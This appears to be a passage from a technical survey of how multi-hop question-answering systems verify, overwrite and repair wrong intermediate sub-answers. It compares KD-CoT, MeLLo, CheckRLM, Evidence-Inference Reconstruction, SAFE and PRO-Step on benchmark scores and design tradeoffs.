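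These interventions corrected 21% of the steps on HotpotQA and 15% on MuSiQue. When the system filled in the blanks but made no corrections, accuracy fell from 56.9% to 46.1% on HotpotQA and from 17.1% to 14.7% on MuSiQue. Among HotpotQA questions that the model could answer without retrieval, Search-in-the-Chain led it to a wrong answer in 6.3%, compared with 9.8% for Verify-and-Edit and 17.7% for ReAct, which gives the model retrieved text at every step. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the figure for Search-in-the-Chain was 12.7%. The systems differ in other ways, so the threshold may account for only part of the improvement.

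The threshold of 1.5 doesn't carry over to other systems because it is a point on this reader's own scale, not a probability. Xu, Pang and colleagues chose it by starting at 1.0 and raising it in steps of 0.1 until the score peaked on a mix of open-domain question sets. The threshold should also depend on the model, because overwriting helps only when the source is more likely than the model to be right on that sub-question. A stronger model will therefore probably need a higher threshold.

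The test for disagreement is also crude. If the reader extracts "George Bernard Shaw" and the model wrote "Shaw", the system wrongly flags a conflict because the model's answer doesn't contain the full extracted name. The overwrite is harmless here, but it requires another round.

MeLLo replaces an answer that contradicts a stored fact. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) designed it in *MQUAKE* to update what a model knows. Their benchmark changes one or more facts and asks multi-hop questions whose answers should change as a result. For example, if Rishi Sunak has replaced Boris Johnson as British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" must also change. One part of the benchmark uses invented changes, and the other uses real changes that took place between 2021 and 2023.

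The benchmark shows why it can be better to keep new facts outside the model. After MEMIT was used to write the invented changes into the weights of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the model recalled 96% of them when asked directly. But it correctly answered only 7.0% of the multi-hop questions that depended on them, compared with 40.5% before the changes.

MeLLo stores changed facts as sentences, without changing the model's weights. For each sub-question, the model generates a tentative answer, and a retriever finds the closest stored sentence. The model then checks whether the two conflict and, if they do, adopts the stored fact. The retriever returns a sentence even when the sub-question doesn't involve a changed fact, so the model also has to detect when the sentence is irrelevant.

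Correcting answers gets harder as the store of facts grows. With GPT-3.5, accuracy on invented changes was 52.1% when the store held only one question's facts and 30.9% when it held the facts for 3,000 questions. Accuracy on real changes was higher, at 91.1% with one question's facts and 85.5% with the facts for all 1,868 questions. Each of the real-change questions depends on only one change, usually a new holder of some office. A question counted as correct if the model got any of three wordings right, so accuracy on a single wording would be lower.

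Early scores on this benchmark also need careful interpretation. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that 998 of the 3,000 gold answers were wrong when all the changes shared one store, because a change made for one question altered a fact that another question relied on. Zhong and colleagues corrected the dataset in September 2024.

The table compares the five rules. TrustMargin chooses between final answers, while the others work on sub-answers.

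| System | When it overwrites | If it finds no useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| KD-CoT | The trained verifier prefers the reader's answer or writes its own | The verifier still decides |
| GenGround | The model cites a passage that leads it to a different answer | Keeps the model's answer |
| Search-in-the-Chain | The reader disagrees and its confidence is above a threshold | Keeps the model's answer, unless it was blank |
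| MeLLo | The closest stored fact contradicts the model's answer | Keeps the model's answer |
| TrustMargin | The retrieved answer's score is above a threshold | Tends to keep the model's answer |

Keeping the answer when there is no evidence is sensible if the model is usually right, but it leaves the answer unverified. The log should mark such an answer as unchecked so that someone tracing an error later doesn't assume a source supported it.

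### Wrong answers as search leads

A wrong sub-answer can sometimes help a system find the right one. In *Can Hallucinations Be Useful?*, Sengupta and Wang (2026) argue that a small model's wrong answer is often close to the truth. Their system has Qwen2.5-7B answer the whole question without reasoning first. The model then explains its answer as a series of triples, and the system uses each triple as a search query. Finally, the model reads the question, its first answer, the triples and the retrieved passages, and answers again.

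In one HotpotQA case, the model placed a football player named Bannan in the Big Ten Conference, based on the incorrect claim that he had played for Penn State. Searching for that claim brought up a passage showing that he had played for Colorado. Another passage covered Colorado's move to the Pac-12 Conference, and the model corrected its answer. The method failed on a question about an actor's 1940 film because the model wrote a placeholder instead of guessing the film's title, and the search found the wrong film.

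On 500 questions from each of three benchmarks, the system averaged 20.2% exact matches, compared with 17.3% for ordinary retrieval with the original question. When the model answered again without its first answer and triples as input, the average fell to 14.4%.

That last figure is weaker support for the claim than it looks. In this version, the system appears to have used the same guess-based searches and hidden only the guess from the model. If so, the passages found through the guesses did worse on all three benchmarks than those found with the original question. The full system's advantage would then come from letting the model fall back on its first answer rather than from better searches. To test the search itself, the study would have needed to use the same final prompt with passages from each kind of query.

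The second answer also did considerable harm. Across the three benchmarks, 163 wrong answers became right, but 71 of the 211 answers that were initially right, about a third, became wrong.

The Bannan case still suggests that a doubtful answer can be useful in a search that checks it. A search for "Bernard Shaw, citizenship, United Kingdom" contains the wrong country but will probably find a biography of Shaw, which can correct the error. The search for the next hop should wait for the check, because the wrong country would be the subject of that query.

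### What "verified" can mean

In all these systems, a verified sub-answer is one that agrees with a source or that the verifier prefers. It can still be false if the source is inaccurate or out of date, or answers a different question from the one the model was working on.

One ChatGPT failure that Wang and colleagues describe shows how easily this goes wrong. ChatGPT was asked for the head coach of the team that won the 2009 AFC Championship Game, one of the two games that decide who plays in the Super Bowl. It named the Indianapolis Colts and their coach, Jim Caldwell.

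The Colts won the championship game of the 2009 season in January 2010, beating the New York Jets 30–17. The Pittsburgh Steelers won the January 2009 game, which belonged to the 2008 season, 23–14 against the Baltimore Ravens. Football records often label these games by season, so ChatGPT's answer was correct on a common reading of the question. A verifier that changed "Colts" to "Steelers" would switch readings, but the change would appear in a log as a repaired hallucination. The "is" in the question about the coach is also ambiguous, since it could mean the coach today.

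Another KD-CoT case asks which governor of Arizona in 2009 had suffered from breast cancer. In its original chain, ChatGPT answered the first sub-question with only Jan Brewer, then made up a 2006 diagnosis for her. The system replaced Brewer with Janet Napolitano. Both held the office that year, since Napolitano left in January and Brewer took over. The replacement helped because Napolitano fits the rest of the question. But the sub-question "Who was the Arizona's Governor in 2009?" doesn't distinguish between them, so the verifier may have picked the right one by chance. A safer design would keep both names and use the next hop to rule one out.

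People also find ambiguous questions harder to check. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025) presents multi-hop questions, some of which contain a name that several things share. When annotators checked a sample of the answers against Wikipedia and Wikidata, their agreement (Cohen's κ) was 0.77 for unambiguous questions and 0.53 for ambiguous ones.

A source can also be out of date. GenGround's tests used copies of Wikipedia from 2017 and 2018, which was reasonable for benchmarks of about that age. A deployed system using the same copies could overwrite a newer, correct answer with an old one. MeLLo addresses the opposite problem, in which the source is newer than the model. A rule that always favors either the source or the model will get one of these cases wrong, so a system needs both the date of its evidence and the date the question refers to.

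Old facts left in memory can still mislead a model after it collects newer ones. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) describes cases in which obsolete facts in an AI agent's memory led it to replace a correct answer with an outdated one. In one case, Qwen3 changed its answer from Italy, the latest value, to France, an earlier one.

Benchmarks can reward the same mistake. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025), an audit of question sets based on knowledge graphs, found that WebQSP's gold answer to "Who is the president of Peru now?" was Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. Its gold answer for where Andy Murray started playing tennis was "2005". KD-CoT's verifier was trained on some WebQSP questions and tested on others, so learning the benchmark's outdated facts and labeling habits could have raised its score. Some of the questions it "broke" may also have had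 a correct answer that the benchmark didn't list.

Agreement among several passages isn't proof either. In *What External Knowledge is Preferred by LLMs?*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave models passages in which they had replaced the true answer with a false one of the same type, such as Canada instead of the United States. When the passages were relevant and supported one another, GPT-4 gave the false answer to 86.5% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 52.2% when key pieces of the supporting evidence were removed. Newer models may do this less often. But a verifier that counts matching passages has the same weakness if they all repeat one mistaken source, so it should count copies of the same text only once.

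## Writing the correction into the chain and continuing

A better sub-answer helps only if the model's later text uses it. Suppose a model working on the *Candida* question has written, "Shaw was a citizen of the United Kingdom, so I need a British party that began in 1933," and the verifier has selected Ireland instead. The system can use the correction in four ways, and each leaves the old error in a different place.

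| Method | What the model reads when it continues | Where the old error can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the wrong words | The same text, with "Ireland" in place of "the United Kingdom" | In text that depended on those words, such as "a British party" |
| Delete from the error onward and regenerate | Only the text before the cut | In the kept text if the cut comes too late, or in new text if the model repeats the mistake |
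| Append a note | The original text, then "Correction: Shaw was a citizen of Ireland" | In everything already written |
| Discard the reasoning and answer afresh | The question and the retrieved passages | In the choice of passages, because the wrong country directed the search |

### What each method leaves behind

Swapping in the correct answer is simplest before the model has written anything that depends on the wrong one, but even then one edit may not be enough. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) describes an editor that replaces the first words that break an instruction, then lets the model continue. In its example, a model told to reason in Chinese starts in English, and the editor keeps making replacements until the model continues in Chinese without further edits. A model may similarly return to a wrong fact if it assigns high probability to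 it, so the system should also check the text that follows a swap.

Models sometimes ignore inserted text. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) added sentences to the reasoning of models that were deciding whether to blackmail someone or expose wrongdoing. Sentences written by hand or by another model had no visible effect on the nearby reasoning in 14–26% of cases, compared with 7–11% for sentences that the model itself had produced when the researchers sampled repeatedly from that point. Those models were making decisions, whereas Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane tested questions of fact and found that Qwen3-4B usually followed a replaced entity. Sampling until the model writes the right answer itself doesn't help if the model doesn't know it.

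Deletion removes the text that depended on the error, but the model may write the same thing again. Macar and colleagues found that deleted ideas often reappeared later in the reasoning. It is therefore safer to delete from the error onward and write in the correct sub-answer before letting the model continue. On a knowledge graph, the system can instead choose a different entity. *KG-Reasoner* (2026) describes a model that, when it reaches a dead end, returns to the previous entity and picks another of that entity's neighbors.

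*Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested deletion on finished chains. A small diagnostic model finds the earliest failure, and the system keeps everything before it and regenerates the rest. With Qwen3-8B, this turned 20–23% of wrong answers into exact matches, compared with 10–17% for starting over, and took about half the time or less. The researchers used the gold answers to select only wrong answers for the tests. A deployed system would have to predict which chains had failed, and it would damage some correct ones.

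Where the chain is cut also matters. When a false belief leads to a bad search, Jiao and colleagues cut at the search query, which leaves the reasoning behind the query in place. In the *Candida* chain, the model would still read that Shaw was a citizen of the United Kingdom. The repair rate was 13% for misdirected searches, compared with 24% for faulty reasoning from sufficient evidence. Leaving the error in the chain may be one reason for the lower rate, although misdirected searches are also harder to repair because the system has to find new evidence.

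Appending a note is the easiest method to build, but it leaves the wrong answer with the most influence. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) tested short texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." With one exception, the models still leaned toward Thursday more than they did when Thursday was the day of some other event. In six models, blocking the answer's direct access to the first sentence made no difference, because that sentence had already affected how the model processed later words, including the correction. The study measured probabilities, and a small shift toward Thursday may not change the answer.

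A model can also acknowledge a correction without acting on it. In *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), models acknowledged a correction in 93.5% of coding tasks but revised their work in only 86.4%. Replacing the conversation with a summary raised the success rate but also increased traces of the old assumption. A system that summarizes its history should therefore correct it first.

Answering afresh avoids these problems by leaving out the model's earlier text. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) gives examples, some from GPT-5.2, of errors in a model's earlier replies that carried over into later ones, but not when the researchers omitted the earlier replies. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) cites evidence that omitting earlier replies recovers much of the accuracy models lose over a long conversation.

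### CheckRLM: editing the reasoning as the model writes it

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckRLM*, built a system that swaps wrong facts for right ones while a reasoning model is still working:

1. The reasoning model writes a paragraph and pauses.
2. A second model, the checker, lists the factual claims in the paragraph that bear on the question. It sees the question and this paragraph, but no earlier reasoning.
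3. The system searches with the original question and with each claim, and keeps the top three passages from each search.
4. The checker compares the paragraph with the passages and makes the smallest edit that corrects it. If the facts are right or the passages are irrelevant, it leaves the paragraph alone.
5. The reasoning model continues from the edited text, for up to ten rounds of checking.

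One question is when the director of the film *Slap Her... She's French* was born. In its first paragraph, QwQ-32B placed the film in the 1980s and guessed that the director was someone like David Zucker. After the search found a passage about the film, the checker changed the date to 2002 and the director to Melanie Mayron. The model then gave a wrong birth date for Mayron. A search using that claim found the correct date, October 20, 1952, and the checker replaced the wrong one.

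When the system checked only the finished reasoning, it failed on the same question. By then, the model had named Jim Abrahams as the director and given a birth date for him, so the searches were about Abrahams. They returned evidence that Mayron was the director but no passage with Mayron's birth date, and the model answered 1965.

The table gives F1 scores with QwQ-32B as the reasoning model. Search-o1 lets the model search as it reasons and adds condensed results to its text, without correcting what the model has already written.

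| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 38.4 | 34.6 | 18.5 |
| Plain retrieval, one search | 52.7 | 46.4 | 19.3 |
| Search-o1 | 62.0 | 71.4 | 33.3 |
| CheckRLM, Llama-3.3-70B checker | 66.3 | 73.4 | 39.6 |
| Same checker, used only after reasoning | 58.8 | 60.2 | 31.5 |
| CheckRLM, Qwen2.5-14B checker | 61.6 | 65.5 | 33.3 |

CheckRLM's lead over Search-o1 depends on the checker. The Llama checker has more than twice as many parameters as the reasoning model. With the 14-billion-parameter checker, CheckRLM only matched Search-o1 on MuSiQue and scored lower on the other two benchmarks, although extra training for the checker closed most of the gap.

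The checker can also add facts missing from the model's output. In the film example, the model had only guessed at the director, and the checker wrote in the name. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this sometimes happens, even though the checker's instructions forbid adding information. Some of the improvement may therefore come from giving the model answers rather than correcting its mistakes.

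Checking during reasoning beat checking afterward by 7.5 to 13.2 points on these benchmarks with the Llama checker, and by up to 17.9 points with other pairs of models. On SimpleQA, where most questions need only one fact, the gain with the Llama checker was 1.7 points. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that early corrections help most. But checking during reasoning also allows a new search after each correction, as when Mayron's name led to Mayron's birth date, so the comparison measures the combined effect of earlier correction and better searching. Repeating the final check until it found nothing to change would help separate the two effects.

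Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify the check at which an edit first introduced each fact in the gold reasoning. Most facts entered at the first or second check, while those for MuSiQue's later hops mostly entered at the second to fourth. In a separate count in the same paper, most corrections came at checks two to five. The exact timing is therefore unclear, but few corrections came late in either analysis.

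Small edits worked about as well as longer ones. Adding a summary of the retrieved passages to each correction changed F1 by 0.2 points or less on HotpotQA and MuSiQue and lowered it by 1.9 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The summaries also caused a problem when a search found nothing useful. The checker tended to write that into the reasoning, which could lead the model to treat the question as unanswerable and stop. Recording failed searches only in the system's log would avoid this.

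On 2WikiMultiHopQA, CheckRLM used about 1,360 tokens and 3.3 seconds per question, compared with 910 tokens and 1.8 seconds for the reasoning model alone and 2,010 tokens and 3.9 seconds for Search-o1. Xu and colleagues don't specify whether the token counts include the passages that the checker reads, which could add considerably to the total.

### Evidence-Inference Reconstruction: answering afresh

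*Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (EIR; Diehl and Lim, 2026) instead leaves wrong reasoning uncorrected. A model reads documents one at a time while keeping a list of what it still needs to know and a list of its conclusions so far. The system separately stores an exact copy of every sentence the model reads. When the reading ends, a new call to the same model answers using only the question and the stored sentences, without seeing the lists, the earlier reasoning or the model's proposed answer.

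One question asks who the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham, was. According to the documents, his mother was Eleanor de Bohun, and her sister was Mary de Bohun. Reflexion, a system that retries a question using written feedback on its failed attempts, read both facts but answered Eleanor in all five attempts. In a separate demonstration, EIR also reached a wrong answer while reading, but the fresh call gave the correct answer, Mary.

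The main tests used 1,000 questions from each of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, with 10 or 20 paragraphs supplied per question. The table averages the results for two models from 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini. Agentic SSR checks each proposed action before carrying it out.

| Method | F1 | Model calls per question | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reading and answering | 47.9 | 3.2 | $3.11 |
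| Agentic SSR | 47.5 | 35.3 | $26.81 |
| Reflexion, up to five attempts | 58.6 | 12.4 | $11.49–12.74 |
| EIR | 66.9 | 4.9 | $7.38 |
| All paragraphs in one call | 65.6 | 1.0 | $1.67 |

EIR beat Reflexion even though Reflexion used the gold answer to decide when to stop. But giving the model all the paragraphs in one call scored almost as high as EIR for less than a quarter of the cost, so the model doesn't need to choose what to read from a collection this small.

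Selective reading matters more in a large collection. Diehl and Lim also ran the HotpotQA questions against 5.2 million Wikipedia paragraphs, where they could compare the answer the model proposed at the end of its search with the answer from the fresh call. This is the most direct test of discarding the reasoning, because both answers come from the same search. Among runs in which the model had submitted a valid answer, the fresh call raised F1 from 43.6 to 64.8 for GPT-4.1 Mini and from 55.0 to 61.9 for Haiku 4.5. It produced 309 new exact matches and lost 53. Some of these changes may reflect wording rather than reasoning, since the fresh call had its own instructions.

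The fresh call can't supply evidence that the model never retrieved. In the main tests, EIR had missed at least one required paragraph in 45% of the answers that didn't exactly match the gold answer, and in about 65% of those on MuSiQue. Adding the missing paragraphs produced an exact match in 27% of these cases, while repeating the call with the old evidence did so in only 1%. On the *Candida* question, a search for British parties could leave the fresh call with no evidence about Fine Gael.

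This suggests that correcting sub-answers during the search should still help EIR, and Diehl and Lim tested a version that does so. When one of the model's conclusions changed, the system made extra calls to revise the conclusions that depended on it. This version scored lower than ordinary EIR in five of six combinations of model and benchmark. The revisions themselves probably didn't cause the drop, because scores on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA hardly changed when the system made the same extra calls but ignored the revisions. On MuSiQue, where later steps depend most on earlier ones, applying the revisions added about 2 points for each model, although only the gain for Haiku 4.5 was statistically significant. The model made the revisions itself, with no outside source to check them.

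### One fact at a time or all at once

EIR gives the final call all its evidence together, while CheckRLM corrects facts as the model reaches them. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) reports results that seem to favor the gradual approach. Eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 1,186 chemistry questions of one to four hops. Their average accuracy was 37.2% without documents, 69.1% when they received the exact passages each question was written from, and 80.9% when they searched for themselves in up to five rounds, writing a partial answer before each new search.

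Much of that advantage came from being able to write out reasoning. GPT-4o, for instance, averaged 10 tokens per answer with the ideal passages, compared with 449 when it searched in rounds. Astaraki and colleagues therefore gave three models the same ideal passages and told them to reason step by step. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Ideal passages | Ideal passages, step by step | Searching in rounds |
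|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 78.1 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.1 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 73.3 | 83.2 | 86.1 |

The instruction closed about four-fifths of the gap, leaving 3 to 4 points. Those points might come from receiving evidence gradually, but the searching models also read more text. Each search returned ten passages, and some may have explained a term or relationship that the ideal passages left out. Giving models the ideal passages one hop at a time would help separate these explanations, but that experiment hasn't been run. For now, the benefit of presenting verified facts one by one looks small at most. The stronger reason to verify each fact in turn is that the next search may depend on it.

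Searching in rounds also did some harm. After searching, models answered wrongly an average of 6.7% of the questions they could answer from memory. The rate ranged from 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1% for Mistral Large. Accuracy was 31% when a search settled on a substance similar to the right one, compared with 85% otherwise, though harder questions probably account for part of that difference.

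### Choosing a method

CheckRLM and EIR used different models and document collections, so their scores don't show which design is better. The results do support some practical choices:

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| All the documents fit in one prompt | Give the model everything in one call and have it reason step by step |
| One or two hops and a small budget | Search, then answer afresh from the passages |
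| Three or more hops, with reasoning the developer can edit | Check each paragraph and swap in corrections before the next search |
| Three or more hops, with hidden reasoning | Use one call per sub-question, check each sub-answer, and answer afresh at the end |
| A finished chain with a known error | Cut just before the error, write in the correct answer and regenerate |

If a system can't check every sub-answer in a long chain, it should prioritize those that will go into a later search query.

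### Hosted models with hidden reasoning

Companies that offer models over the internet often hide the reasoning or show only a summary, so a developer can't pause the model after a paragraph and edit its reasoning as CheckRLM does. To do this, the developer generally has to run the model themselves or use a service that can continue a partly written chain.

A developer using a hosted model can work in separate rounds, as KD-CoT did with ChatGPT, so that the chain is in the prompts rather than in the model's hidden reasoning. On the *Candida* question, the developer's program would record "Ireland" and ask which Irish party began in 1933, leaving out the model's earlier reply about the United Kingdom. Because the program writes each prompt, it can replace the wrong answer instead of adding a note beneath it. The developer still can't edit the reasoning within each call, so each sub-question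 should require only one fact or calculation.

EIR also works with hosted models, including the two in its tests, because it only has to control what goes into each prompt. A developer could combine the two designs by checking each sub-answer before the next search, storing the source passages, and using a fresh model call to answer from the question and those passages. Neither study tested this combination. It would address EIR's main weakness but require at least one check per hop, and the final answer would still need its own check.

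## Training models to find and repair wrong steps

Telling a model to review its own steps often lowers its accuracy, although it would take less work than checking every hop against a source. Training models to do this has worked better, but part of the gain probably comes from general help with the question rather than from repairing errors.

### Why asking for a self-check is often not enough

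*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) tested self-checking on five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, and each had ten passages, including all those needed to answer it. The models wrote one small step at a time. In the self-feedback condition, the model judged each step after writing it and could retry a faulty one up to three times. In the SAFE condition, a separately trained feedback model judged the steps instead. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

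| Model | No feedback | Self-feedback | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8 | 74.9 | 85.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.7 | 75.1 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 74.3 | 85.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.6 | 77.5 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 74.1 | 84.3 |
| Average | 76.7 | 75.2 | 85.1 |

Self-feedback lowered accuracy for four of the five models and raised it for Llama 3.1 8B, which had started well behind the others. Accuracy here is the share of answers that a judging model found to mean the same as the gold answer. On exact match, self-feedback raised the average from 48.9% to 52.4%. It seems to have brought the answers' wording closer to the benchmark's while making slightly fewer of them correct.

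When asked whether Missisa Lake and Lake Eden are in the same country, the model placed Lake Eden in New York because a passage mentioned a community there called Eden. It then approved its own step, although another passage put the lake in Alberta. On a question about Tucson, the self-check directed the model to find the population of Phoenix, failed to find it in the passages, and told the model to consult outside sources. More retries raised the number of model calls to nearly 60 per question with little gain in accuracy, while SAFE needed fewer than 15.

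Telling a model to look for errors can also make it invent corrections. Feng and colleagues told eight models to correct the false equations in their math prompts, and accuracy rose for five and fell for three. Llama 3.2 1B attempted a correction in 51.5% of its responses, up from 2.25%, but nearly all of these attempts left an error in place or added a new one. Its accuracy fell from 40.7% to 26.8%.

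These models were at least capable of solving the problems, but a model that checks an obscure fact without a source often can't produce a better answer. Sadi and colleagues found this when they asked their questions again in isolation.

### SAFE: a feedback model for every step

Kwon and colleagues require each step to state one relation and link it to one passage, such as "Passage 3 gives Shaw's citizenship as Irish." They sort faulty steps into four categories with ten error types. The examples here apply these error types to the *Candida* question.

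| Category | Error types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Overthinking, inefficiency, off-topic step, redundancy | Looking up Shaw's Nobel Prize |
| Attribution | Unsupported claim, premature attribution, missed information, contradiction | Writing "United Kingdom" when the passage gives Ireland |
| Logical | Logical fallacy | Assuming that a party is Irish because one of its members was |
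| Final answer | Wrong conclusion | Finding Ireland and 1933, then naming Fianna Fáil |

Overthinking means continuing after reaching the answer. An inefficient step neither finds nor connects any information. Premature attribution means skipping a link, such as looking up when a director died before finding out who directed the film. The categories cover badly chosen steps and false inferences as well as wrong facts, so this feedback model looks for more kinds of error than a loop that checks only sub-answers.

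To train it, Kwon and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b write about 3,900 valid chains and then insert errors to make about 7,600 faulty examples, each with a known error type and location. They trained a first version, studied where it failed in use, and added 848 hard cases with corrected feedback. The final set has 11,515 examples, about the sum of the two rounded counts, so those counts seem to include the hard cases.

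The feedback model is a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B. It takes the question, the passages and the steps so far as input, and outputs an error type, a diagnosis and guidance. In one training example, the question is whether the directors of two films come from the same country. The steps so far establish that the first director is from Germany and the second from America, and the next step repeats that the first is German. In the feedback, the error type is redundancy, the diagnosis is that the step adds nothing, and the guidance is to compare Germany with America.

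Average accuracy was 8.4 points higher with this feedback than with no feedback. Llama 3.1 8B gained 19.0 points and the other four gained between 3.6 and 8.0. The average gain was largest on MuSiQue, at 11.1 points, and smallest on HotpotQA, at 4.7.

The five models started 14 points apart and ended within 1.6 points of one another. Kwon and colleagues see this as a sign that the method works across different models. It could also mean that the feedback model solves much of each question itself. Its guidance can contain the needed facts, as in the example of the two directors, and can include what to look for next after a correct step. The feedback model was also trained on questions from the same three benchmarks. Having it answer the test questions on its own would help show how much of the gain comes from correcting errors.

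Because every prompt contained the gold passages, the tests didn't cover retrieval failure. A wrong sub-answer couldn't lead to a misdirected search, and the feedback model always had the evidence to recognize an error. This may explain why 64.1% of the errors it flagged were procedural. In an open search, false facts would probably make up a larger share of the errors.

The quality of the training questions mattered too. Adding 5,300 examples from questions that Kwon and colleagues had rejected as faulty lowered average accuracy by 4.0 points.

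### PRO-Step: rewarding sound steps

SAFE's feedback model has to run whenever the system answers a question. *PRO-Step* describes a system that uses a critic only during training, so that the answering model learns to take better steps without one.

Many systems learn to search by receiving a reward for a correct final answer. This also rewards a chain that credits *Candida* to Yeats and still ends at Fine Gael. PRO-Step adds a reward for the step itself:

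1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct writes 16 chains for each of 2,000 questions, searching Wikipedia as it goes.
2. A larger model, QwQ-32B, labels each of the roughly 110,000 steps as good or bad and gives a reason. A step is good only if it makes progress that the retrieved documents support.
3. An 8-billion-parameter critic learns to write these reasons and labels.
4. The answering model explores several possible next steps at each point, and the system scores them.
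5. The answering model trains on pairs of steps that continue the same chain, learning to prefer the one with the higher score.

The score of a step s is

V(s) = Q(s) + 0.3 × r(s)

Here r(s) is 1 if the critic labels the step good and 0 if not. Q(s) measures the quality of the paths through that step, mainly by the F1 of their final answers, with a 10% discount for each level of depth. Because r(s) has a low weight, a step labeled bad can still score higher than one labeled good if it leads to much better answers.

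The last step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that makes the preferred output more likely relative to the rejected one. It used 15,877 pairs.

PRO-Step averaged 34.5% exact match on five benchmarks, compared with 33.2% for StepSearch, the best competing system, and 32.0% for Search-R1, which learns only from final answers. Its exact-match lead over StepSearch could be due to chance, but its F1 lead (44.1 to 42.0) could not. StepSearch scored slightly higher on MuSiQue.

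Without the critic, PRO-Step's average was 32.7%, so the critic added 1.8 points. It made almost no difference on MuSiQue, where later steps depend most on earlier ones. The size of the gain is uncertain. Raising the critic's weight from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered the average to 31.4%, below the version with no critic, but a weight of 1 gave 33.4%. This irregular pattern suggests that chance differences between training runs affect the scores, and the study doesn't report repeated runs.

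There is better evidence that the critic improved the steps. Among correct answers, the share with at least one flawed earlier step was 40.3% without the critic and 26.8% with it. However, QwQ-32B judged the steps in this comparison and had also labeled the critic's training data, so the model may partly have learned that judge's preferences. "Flawed" includes useless steps as well as false ones. When Claude Opus 4.7 relabeled 500 steps, it agreed closely with QwQ-32B on final answers (κ = 0.82) but hardly at all on steps that consisted only of reasoning (κ = 0.12).

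The trained model also did well after a failed search. On 2WikiMultiHopQA questions where the first search missed the needed passage but a later one found it, PRO-Step answered 52.8% correctly, compared with 47.4% for Search-R1. The comparison is rough because the two systems failed their first searches on different questions. On MuSiQue, they did equally well.

### Advice compared with replacement

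*PRO-Step* also reports a failed attempt to create more training data by repairing chains. For 1,456 questions that the model had got wrong, the researchers kept the chain up to the last sound step, added the critic's feedback on the failure to the prompt, and had the original model continue. They used a repaired chain for training only if its answer scored clearly better than the alternative. The repaired chains increased the training set to 20,567 pairs.

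The model trained on the larger set did worse on all five benchmarks, averaging 23.8% exact match compared with 34.5% for the model trained on the smaller set, even though it ranked more pairs correctly during training (91% compared with 81%).

The researchers attribute the result to the repaired chains being full of commentary on the feedback, such as why the previous step was flawed. On this account, the model learned to respond to feedback that it doesn't receive in normal use. Removing the commentary from the chains and training again would test this explanation.

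Despite this failure, advice may still help a model that receives it while answering. SAFE gives advice at every step, and its models improve. The problem in PRO-Step was that the advice left traces in the repaired text. A chain repaired by advice might read, "The previous step relied on where Shaw lived, so I should check citizenship instead." A chain repaired by replacement would read, "Shaw was a citizen of Ireland," which is the kind of text the model should write in normal use. Replacement therefore looks safer for making training data, as long as nothing later in the chain still depends on the old answer.

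A checker can correct a chain as the model writes it by giving advice or by replacing a wrong sub-answer. Advice works only if the model follows it, and Kwon and colleagues found that models sometimes ignored accurate guidance. Replacement avoids this problem, but it requires the checker to know the right answer, and it can't fix a redundant search or a badly chosen sub-question. A sensible design would replace false sub-answers and use advice for procedural errors. Testing this design would require giving a model the same checker's findings both as advice and as replacements.

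### Backtracking, editing and early correction

*KG-Reasoner* trains a model to notice wrong steps by inserting errors into correct reasoning chains, writing the corrections, and fine-tuning the model on the results. It also adds a backtracking option to the model's search tool, so the model can go back when it reaches a dead end in a knowledge graph.

Backtracking raised accuracy by 1.3 to 3.2 points with Qwen3-30B-A3B and by 1.2 to 4.4 points with Llama 3.1 8B across four benchmarks. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of training on errors from the effect of being able to backtrack. Most of the system's advantage over an older pipeline, 7 to 13 points, came from letting the model search and reason in one continuous chain.

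After this fine-tuning, KG-Reasoner uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for correct formatting and up to 0.8 for searching. The model gets the full 0.8 for two searches, whether or not they find anything useful. A wrong answer after two useless searches can therefore score 1.3, almost as much as the 1.5 for a correct answer without a search. This reward scheme encourages the model to search but, unlike PRO-Step's critic, doesn't reward sound steps.

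CheckRLM trains the checker and leaves the reasoning model unchanged. Xu and colleagues sampled several checker outputs for the same paragraph of reasoning and had GPT-4o-mini pick the best and worst. This gave 2,351 pairs for listing factual claims and 2,960 for correcting them, all from 2WikiMultiHopQA questions. The preferred corrections changed only what the documents contradicted and added no commentary, so they avoided the kind of text that PRO-Step blames for its failure.

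DPO on these pairs raised F1 for the 14-billion-parameter checker with QwQ-32B from 65.5 to 71.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, from 33.3 to 36.2 on MuSiQue and from 61.6 to 63.2 on HotpotQA. The untrained 70-billion-parameter checker still did better on all three. Training the smaller checker on only one kind of pair lowered its HotpotQA score to about 60, probably because a good correction depends on searching for the right claim.

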